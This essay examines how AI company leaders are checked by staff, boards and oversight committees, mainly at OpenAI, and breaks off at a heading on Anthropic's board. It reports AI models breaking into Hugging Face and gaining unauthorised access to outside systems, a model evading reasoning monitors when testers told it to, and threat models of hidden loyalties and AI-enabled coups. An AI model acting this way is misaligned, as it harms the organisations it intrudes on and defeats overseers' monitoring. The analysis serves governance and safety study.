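An employee who disagrees with a leader can usually stay silent instead of pretending to agree. In 2000 the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that the staff of many organisations come to share the belief that raising problems is pointless or dangerous. They called the result organisational silence. They traced it partly to managers who fear criticism, think they know best and regard disagreement as unhealthy, and they expected it to be more common where a few people at the top make decisions.

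Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin tested part of this in 2003 by interviewing 40 employees in several industries. They found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. The sample was small, and most people with a few years' experience could probably remember one such occasion, so the figure is better evidence of how normal silence is than of how often it hides something serious.

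James Detert and Amy Edmondson found in 2011 that people also follow unspoken rules about when to speak. They avoid embarrassing the boss in public or going over his head, and they think they need solid data or a solution before they mention a problem. That last rule is particularly unhelpful in AI safety, where an early sign of danger is often a strange test result that nobody can explain yet. People may bring these rules from earlier jobs, so a leader who sincerely welcomes criticism may hear little of it unless he asks specific people for it.

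A problem can go unreported even when many people know about it. If ten engineers notice the same fault and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 35% chance that the leader hears nothing. The leader may reasonably but wrongly conclude that nobody is worried.

Directors have a similar reason to stay quiet. Morck thinks that being known as a "loose cannon" may damage a director's career more than being known as a yes man, whereas Fama and Jensen expected directors to want a reputation for careful monitoring. The chief executive also usually sets the agenda, so he can frame a question to make objections seem irrelevant.

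### Dependence on the leader

Some people are willing to object but can't afford to. For example, an engineer who would lose $4 million of shares if she were dismissed, and who thinks objecting carries a 5% risk of dismissal, faces an expected loss of $200,000, while most of the benefit of preventing a disaster would go to strangers. A successful launch would also make her shares more valuable, so she has a reason to hope her worries are unfounded.

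OpenAI used to extend this dependence to people who had already left. It required departing employees to sign lifetime promises not to criticise the company, called non-disparagement agreements, to keep equity they had already earned. That equity was often most of what the company had paid them, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. The practice went back to at least 2019 and became public in May 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who described Microsoft's test in India, refused to sign and told a journalist. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he had said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI.

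Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, had not known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former employees from the promise. The terms would have made it harder for remaining employees to find out why their colleagues had left, though they never stopped anyone from objecting while working at OpenAI.

Departures can make a company more uniform even without such terms. When sceptics leave, the average opinion moves closer to the leader's even if nobody changes their mind. Transformer counted eight people known for concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. Four of them appeared not to have signed the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return. Each may have had good reasons to go, and OpenAI had reportedly dismissed one of the four for leaking.

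### How often directors object

Boards meet in private, so researchers rarely see how directors treat a chief executive's proposals. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses a year of complete minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

The directors voted against the chief executive's view in 0.9% of decisions and partly departed from it in another 1.5%, for a total of about 2.5% (the two figures are rounded). On business matters the figure was only 1%. In 99% of cases they had only one proposal to approve or reject. One chief executive picked a new strategic partner himself and told the directors about it as an update. They voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

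The same directors did ask for more information on 8% of the matters they discussed, and they took an initiative of their own on about the same share. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal. Two of the four chief executives who left or were leaving did so under pressure from their boards, although their departures may have looked voluntary to outsiders. A chief executive who knows this can happen may drop unpopular proposals before a vote.

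At two companies, the directors thought the chief executive's budget was much too large. One board demanded specific cuts and got a new budget. The other approved the budget unchanged after the chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence in him. That made the budget a question of whether to keep him, which directors are much more reluctant to reopen. A founder whom investors regard as irreplaceable could do this even more easily.

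Opposition was probably easier at the companies in this study than at AI developers, because the law barred their chief executives from sitting on the board and government ministers appointed the directors. On the other hand, a director might have talked a chief executive out of a bad idea in private before a meeting, and that conversation would not appear in the minutes.

The evidence from China is more extensive because in 2004 its regulator began requiring listed companies to disclose how independent directors voted. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected 859 proposals on which at least one director had dissented by 2012. They compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not explain the results. Directors in their first term, who could still be reappointed, dissented less than colleagues in their second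 and final term. Directors with stronger reputations dissented more.

Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna found a related pattern in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*. Directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, or in the 60 days before a chair's departure. Even then, they tended to give mild reasons and rarely criticised management openly. Both studies suggest that directors often have doubts they voice only when they owe less to the person in charge. Fixed terms without reappointment might therefore draw out more objections, but boards would lose directors just as they had learned the business.

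Directors' dissent seldom defeated a proposal in China, but outsiders took it as a sign that something might be wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that the company's share price fell by 2.6% on average around the time the dissent was disclosed, that banks lent it less and that regulators took more action against it. Dissenters later gained more seats on other boards. Khanna and Ma were less optimistic and thought that openly challenging management might also hurt a director's chances of getting other board seats. In the United States, where the large AI companies are based, companies do not have to publish individual directors' votes, so a lone objector there has less effect and earns less credit.

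### Warnings and dismissals at OpenAI

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, September 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. The employees said that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed.

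According to DT Next's version of the article, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took all such concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and was strengthening security in research and testing. The reporters had seen the messages, which are better evidence than recollection alone. The article disclosed that the reporters' employer, The New York Times, is suing OpenAI over copyright.

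The two employees spoke up despite any pressure to keep quiet, but they had no authority to stop a test and no way to reach someone who had that authority and did not also want to meet the launch date. Other staff told the reporters that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the security chief, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved. The article does not identify the executives who answered the emails, so it is not evidence that any one leader overruled the warning.

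It also can't show how often OpenAI ignores its employees, because an ignored warning becomes news when something goes wrong, while a heeded one usually leaves nothing to report. The public heard about the researchers' concerns over GPT-6.1 Astra only because OpenAI canceled a planned launch. If a company acts on 90 of 100 warnings, and the press learns of a fifth of the ignored ones but only one in a hundred of the others, about two thirds of the warnings the public hears about will be ignored ones. Executives may also have dismissed many warnings that turned out to be wrong.

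In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the company had told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

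OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not describe the violations, and may have been unable to do so without exposing more secrets. A company that shares secrets with outside evaluators needs to control who sends what. The public evidence is not enough to tell which account is right.

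Whichever account of the dismissals is true, they could discourage other employees from speaking openly. Employees who cannot tell whether their colleagues broke a rule or annoyed a superior are safest saying less to everyone. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's handling of the matter had chilled open disagreement. OpenAI had already reportedly dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaks, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was not clear what they were supposed to have leaked. Whistleblower law may protect some employees, but few want to risk their jobs to find out. OpenAI could reassure its staff without publishing any secrets if it let the committee examine the evidence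 and announce whether it agreed.

David Robinson left voluntarily soon afterwards. The Indian Express reported that he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down.

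A resignation essay is one person's account, and people who are content with their employer seldom write one. But Robinson knew OpenAI's release process unusually well, and a researcher at Anthropic has made a similar complaint. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, resigned in February 2026 with a letter about how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Sharma did not explain exactly what had gone wrong.

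Robinson attributed the problem to culture much more than to fear or obedience. He described people who had succeeded through extreme confidence, and whose approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. If he is right, many of Altman's colleagues go along with fast releases because they agree with them. Protecting dissenters would not change much in a company that has few of them. Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and he pointed to nuclear power and aviation as models for their safeguards.

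## What changes when AI agents do the colleagues' work

Even deferential colleagues limit what a leader can do, because some of them may refuse. A chief executive who wants to release a model against his safety staff's advice still needs engineers to load it onto servers, security staff to open access and lawyers to write the terms of use. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or tell a director, and a leader who expects this may never give the order. If AI agents could do the same jobs, he would no longer need those people, and this check would weaken even if nobody changed the charter, spending limits or release policy.

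Staff can also protect a leader by refusing to work. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, and the board agreed. AI agents would presumably have kept working for whoever was in charge.

Suppose that a decision needs n people to carry it out, and that each independently has a probability p of refusing or reporting it. The probability that nobody does is

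(1 − p)^n.

If each person independently has a 2% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is about 5% for a decision that needs 150 people and about 82% for one that needs 10. Real colleagues influence one another, so adding people helps less than this calculation suggests. But copies of one AI model are much more alike than any group of employees. A thousand agents running the same model with the same instructions may all refuse or all comply, so the check they provide is closer to that of one colleague than that of a thousand.

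Employees also make up for badly written rules. A clerk who receives three invoices for $499 when the approval limit is $500 may ask why, but an agent given only the limit may pay all three. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that human judgement has long covered the gap between companies' rules and their actual practice, and that AI agents remove that judgement. Power then moves to whoever sets the agents' goals and permissions, which could be the chief executive or an engineer the directors have never met. Shariff has not yet tested the framework on a real company.

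### How much of the work agents already do

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% between March and October of that year. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Better models may not explain the whole increase, because researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over.

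By October the agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each researcher every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That is about eight agent workdays for each day of a five-day week, so a researcher who did nothing but check the agents' work would have one hour to check every eight hours of it.

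People still do much of the most important work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. Researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. An earlier post in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), stated that people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

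On these figures, no leader could run OpenAI with agents alone. Still, the work agents do best includes watching training runs, where an engineer might notice that something is wrong. Researchers also value the agents highly. Infobae reported that 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. In another survey, the median researcher said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months.

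Those choices were hypothetical, and OpenAI has been adding people to safety and alignment work. Its researchers' documented time on that work rose by 77% between January and September, partly through hiring.

Less is public about Anthropic. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has said AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. That gain probably does not apply to whole projects, because they also wait for computing power and test results. If it did, 25 people could do the work of 100.

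### Obedience, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out the most developed version of the argument. It examines how one person or a small group, perhaps led by a head of state or the head of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, which is a more extreme case than a contract or a release. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and AI that could replace those people would remove this obstacle.

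"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers. A leader might command an AI workforce that obeys only him. Someone with influence over a model's training might make it secretly favour one person while appearing to serve everyone, and it could pass this loyalty on to later models it helped to build. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems far stronger than anyone else's.

Obedience and exclusive access also matter for ordinary company decisions. A chief executive with an obedient workforce of agents could have them draft dozens of compute contracts before the finance chief heard of any. With exclusive access to the best model, he would also have better analysis than the directors reviewing his proposals. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this information advantage would increase his real authority.

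The proposed safeguards are meant to replace the check that a large human workforce provided. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write rules against helping anyone seize power illegitimately, and to train models to follow them. Independent auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, and strong security would make it harder for insiders to tamper with a model. Several separate groups would have access to the strongest systems, and developers would disclose what those systems can do and how they are used.

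This is an argument about what could happen, and its full version requires AI that can replace skilled people in many more roles than agents fill today. The version that applies to a company's spending and releases only requires agents that can replace the people who would have objected.

### Fewer witnesses

The public learned of Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India, the edited assessment of Bard and the ignored security warnings at OpenAI largely because insiders talked to reporters. These insiders couldn't stop the decisions, but they had seen enough to describe them later. A company that gives the same work to agents will have fewer people who could report such decisions, even if its leader only wants to save money.

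Agents can also reduce what the remaining staff know about one another's work. OpenAI's September post reported fewer requests in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams had held regular sessions to help with experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as a gain in efficiency, and it surely is one. But researchers usually have to explain an experiment when they ask a colleague for help, so the colleague doesn't learn about it if they ask an agent instead.

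Automation could instead produce more witnesses for a time. If each researcher becomes more productive, a company has a reason to hire more of them, and it could assign some to check the agents. The growth of OpenAI's safety work is consistent with this, though the company attributes part of that growth to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Models that only insiders use

Companies normally use their strongest models internally before releasing them. For example, Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development. A small group could therefore benefit from a model for months before outsiders learned it existed, and a procedure that applied only at release would come too late to prevent this.

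Kwon and Casper explain that internal use is hard for outsiders to see because users, journalists and independent researchers report problems with released models, but not with internal ones. Even regulators depend on what the company tells them. Internal models may also have fewer safeguards and broader permissions, such as being allowed to change the company's code or start training runs. Because companies use them to build the next models, decisions about internal use also affect the models the public eventually gets.

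*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two bodies to govern this. Co-author Mikita Balesni was among the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed.

The Internal Deployment Team would consist of employees with technical and governance expertise. It would test a model before staff began using it, implement limits on access and use, and write a report on the results. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report, consult outside experts if it was unsure, and make the final decision on whether the company could use the model. If it approved the model, the board would also write the policy on who could use it and for what.

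The board could consist of independent experts appointed by the company. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders to employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. For models that affect national security, officials from selected government agencies could sit on the board instead.

This would give the board more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the chief executive. But the board would still get most of its information from a team of employees whose careers depended on the company. The company could also try to disband or overrule the board, and Stix and colleagues themselves cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board as a warning. Adding officials would make the board harder for a chief executive to ignore, but would give the government more influence over the strongest models. Davidson and his co-authors worry about heads of state as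 well as company leaders, so they would probably want more than one branch of government involved.

A single approval would not be enough either, because companies can keep changing an internal model after staff start to use it. Restricting one model also would not necessarily slow the work. In August 2026 OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments. In the training work the company analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. An overseeing board would need to ask what staff would use in place of a restricted model.

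Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies disclose details about their internal models, including roughly how many employees have access, how senior those employees are and how long the models work without human direction. They also ask what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. That figure would measure fairly directly how much opportunity people still have to refuse. A company could report it privately to a regulator if publishing it would help competitors.

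### Can a model refuse its own company?

One reply is that developers can train models to refuse illegitimate orders. A refusal built into every copy of a model could be more reliable than the courage of individual employees, many of whom obey orders they think are wrong. Agents also have no salary or shares to lose by refusing.

Developers already train released models to refuse many harmful requests, so the method works to some extent. But Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with research. Some employees can also change an internal model's instructions. A leader who controls the training, or can choose which version staff use, may be able to remove the refusal. Limiting who can use helpful-only models and requiring several people to approve access would help prevent this.

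Training a model to refuse also conflicts with safety rules against resisting correction or shutdown. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models includes such a rule, and Anthropic has a similar one about shutdown. These rules protect people from a model with bad goals, but a model that always accepts correction will also accept it from a leader who wants it to stop refusing him. Rosenbacke and colleagues support the rule on shutdown but ask who controls the off switch, who decides to use it, and who answers for a failure to use it.

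It is also unclear which orders an agent should refuse. To an agent with little context, a chief executive who orders a dangerous model withdrawn over his product team's objections may look much like one who is abusing his power. Stix and colleagues recommended in 2025 that companies and outside groups develop tests of whether a model could and would assist a coup. For ordinary decisions, it would be equally useful to test whether an agent refuses to release a model without the required approval, even if the chief executive orders the release.

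### What logs can and cannot replace

Agents usually leave records that a company can search later, while employees can make a decision in a conversation that nobody writes down. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

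The same case shows the weakness of logs. A worried employee can decide to call a director or a journalist, but a log is useful only if somebody reads and understands it. Anthropic made the search only after a rival's disclosure, and OpenAI's engineers had been slow to understand the suspicious traffic they saw. Automated monitors can do some of the reading, but they can miss things too. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

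Logs are also a poor check on a leader who can delete them or decide who sees them. They would be a much stronger check if the company sent a copy to someone outside the leader's control. Even a complete log may not show who was responsible, because an agent can go on following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to name a person responsible for each standing instruction.

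### Dependence on people outside the leader's circle

An AI company also needs suppliers, customers and skilled staff, and any of them can withdraw. This reply has the best evidence today. OpenAI reported in a September post that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Building a data centre still takes many people who do not work for the AI company, and a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year needs revenue or investors.

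Outsiders have much less influence over what a company does with computing capacity it already has. A chip supplier can refuse the next order, but it usually does not know which model is running on the chips it delivered. Customers can reject a bad product but have no way to object to an internal model they have never heard of.

Dependence on skilled staff may also decline quickly. The agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. One OpenAI researcher claimed to still be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

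## What a board can stop

A board's strongest power over a chief executive is dismissal. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but reinstated him within five days because nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Nobody had outvoted the directors or taken them to court.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for research. The nonprofit's directors controlled both. Their main duty was to humanity, not to investors, and even Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no seat on the board. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, explained that the directors could therefore act without consulting investors.

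The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know that his colleagues were meeting to vote. They removed him from the board too, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly heard about the decision one minute before the public did. Over the next three days the directors appointed Mira Murati as interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear after she tried to rehire Altman and Brockman.

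By November 20, more than 700 of about 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Nadella offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had reportedly worried that Altman was rushing products to market, changed his mind and supported Altman's return. Venture capital firms also pushed for it, TIME reported. Altman came back, and two directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Adam D'Angelo remained a director.

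According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. If so, the directors were not trying to stop a particular release. But a board that cannot trust what the chief executive tells it will also struggle to judge a release, because he and his staff supply most of the evidence.

### Why the vote did not hold

The directors had formal authority over who led OpenAI, but they could not decide where its employees worked. If they had refused to reinstate Altman, most of the staff could have moved to Microsoft and continued the same research under him. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and might have withheld it. Even a director who thought Altman was dangerous had a reason to take him back, because at Microsoft he would have been beyond the nonprofit's control. Aghion and Tirole's basic model doesn't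 cover this situation, because the subordinate in it may know more than his superior but can't take the project to another company.

Microsoft's offer also made it much easier to threaten to quit, because an engineer who left with 700 others for a waiting job would give up much less than one who resigned alone and lost her pay and colleagues. Staying had also become risky, since the dismissal looked likely to destroy much of the value of the staff's equity, which TIME noted was valuable, in a company worth more than $80 billion. It is therefore unclear from the letter how many people thought the board had misjudged Altman. Some were probably protecting their shares, and some may have signed because everyone around them had.

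The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. The directors may have had legal reasons for their silence, but it left anyone inclined to support them with nothing to defend. Before a board votes to dismiss a founder, it needs an explanation it can publish and a successor who agrees with the decision.

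The employees, who were the people most affected, forced a few directors to reconsider a major decision they had made in secret. Anyone who objects to small groups deciding alone has some reason to welcome that. But employees are likely to defend a popular leader who is making them rich, whether or not he deserves it. The same letter could have saved a chief executive who really had misled his board.

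Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in 2024 that without external oversight, AI companies' self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of "immense profit incentives". They had lost the dispute, so they had a reason to blame the structure more than their own tactics. Still, their board held out against investors for less than a week, despite having unusually strong legal protection from them.

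### OpenAI's agreement with two states

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, with a separate nonprofit that would make charitable grants. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, pointed out that this plan gave the nonprofit no explicit role in AI safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan for about a year. They dropped their objections in October 2025 in return for similar conditions in each state. Delaware's include advance notice of significant corporate governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

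Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares in the company, OpenAI Group. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board can also remove directors, but investors cannot vote them out.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors may put safety ahead of profit but have more discretion over whether to do so. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel in 2024, told TIME that the company's legal form gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

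OpenAI's rule is stricter. It bars directors from releasing a model because it will make money, but they could still justify the release by the company's very broad mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. For example, a director could sincerely argue that an early release serves this mission because it helps companies find their own security flaws.

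When OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, its role was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. By September, Altman had left the committee, and it had gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI dealt with the SSC's safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

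The 2025 agreement confirms that the SSC can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The SSC can therefore stop a model that both the chief executive and the Safety Advisory Group consider safe. The agreement also entitles the SSC to an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The details are in a separate contract that OpenAI has not published.

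A right to approve is stronger than a right to object. If a release needs the committee's approval, the model stays inside the company until the members agree, but if they can only object, the company can release it unless they act. A warning that reaches a busy director too late then has no effect. Kolter has referred in testimony to a "final review" of models, which suggests the committee normally reviews important models before release.

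The Foundation has no comparable power over spending. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to sell material assets or change its mission, but not to sign a contract for computing power, however large. The company's own directors are responsible for those contracts and began to examine them more closely in 2026.

Some of those directors have personal interests in OpenAI's suppliers. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, bases this on documents disclosed in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. The review puts Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. This doesn't prove that OpenAI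 overpaid, and directors with an interest may have left the decisions to others. But it means fewer directors could refuse a deal without losing anything themselves.

### How the committee has used its power

For some time, outsiders had no evidence that the SSC had ever stopped anything. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A few days later, Kolter declined to tell an interviewer whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, saying its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

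Kolter was more forthcoming in May 2026, when he testified in Musk v. Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quoted the transcript in a September report, called this encouraging but noted that the public still lacked details about when and why the committee had acted.

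Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence that OpenAI's board committee does more than approve what management sends it. He gave it in court, although it suited OpenAI for him to show that the nonprofit was in charge. His account of questions causing delays is also plausible, since the Israeli directors in the study of board minutes were much more likely to ask for information than to vote no. But a "delay" could be a two-day wait for a missing test or a two-month wait to fix a serious danger. The company's lack of pushback might mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

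GPT-6 Astra should have been the SSC's hardest case. OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, two days after classifying it as Critical for cybersecurity, a level no earlier model had reached. The SSC has the final say on such releases, according to Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, so it presumably either approved this one or chose not to stop it. Neither of OpenAI's two announcements that week mentions the SSC.

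The committee had to decide whether Astra's better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra stayed within its instructions better than its predecessor and, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It would help outsiders to know how the committee's members weighed these findings. They may have had weeks to do so, since OpenAI first warned about Astra in early August.

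The SSC's role in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is also unclear. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers but did not report that the board was involved. The staff may have stopped the model before it reached the directors.

### What critics found and what OpenAI changed

The September report by Not For Private Gain examined whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to the two states. The coalition's lawyers had several main complaints about oversight. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The SSC consisted entirely of part-time directors and had no publicly known staff of its own. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what, if anything, the committee had done before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

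OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the overlap between the boards keeps the mission and commercial success together and avoids "fragmented governance". This is a reasonable argument, since directors who attend the company's meetings know much more about it than separate charity trustees would, and they can raise safety concerns while a plan is still taking shape. But the overlap makes the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors much less useful, because most of the people who hold that power would have to remove themselves.

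The agreement required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement, though only barely.

The agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, and OpenAI said an existing director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. On that reading, a director should have left the company's board, but none did. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors (88%) sat on both boards in October 2025. After two appointments in July and Christiano's in September, nine of eleven (82%) did.

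The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run a digital bank and a large financial company. Both companies are OpenAI customers. This is a milder conflict than owning shares in a supplier, and customers have their own reasons to want safe models. The conflict could still make a director reluctant to delay a product his company is waiting for.

Christiano is a more independent choice than the critics' complaint about timing suggests, and an unlikely one for a company that wanted a quiet director. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. He later advised the US government on testing AI models, and the Foundation announced that in that role he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put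 the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano will not be able to stop a release by himself. The Safety and Security Committee had four members in late 2025, and all but Kolter also served on the company's board. If those four remain alongside Christiano and the committee decides by majority, he and Kolter will need one of the other three to vote with them to block a release.

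OpenAI has not visibly resolved the complaint about staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, testified in Musk v. Altman that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant that the Foundation has no oversight role. But the Foundation hired its first full-time employees only in March 2026, and the hires it announced were mostly for grants and general operations. The November critics continued to question whether the SSC had enough support.

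Under the California agreement, the company must provide any staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable. So if the SSC lacks staff, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation's directors have not insisted on getting them.

The complaint about the July break-in is the most serious. On June 27, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI could have told the SSC on any of these dates. The committee's power covers development as well as release, so it could have demanded better monitoring if it had known.

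OpenAI assigned the SSC to oversee its investigation after the break-in, but that role came too late to prevent the break-in itself. OpenAI has also changed its safeguards, and by November was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external uses. That month it wrote that the SSC may oversee its safety decisions at the research and internal-use stages as well as at release. This partly answers the critics, because it would involve the committee earlier. But OpenAI has not explained publicly what the committee knew before July.

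### Anthropic's board

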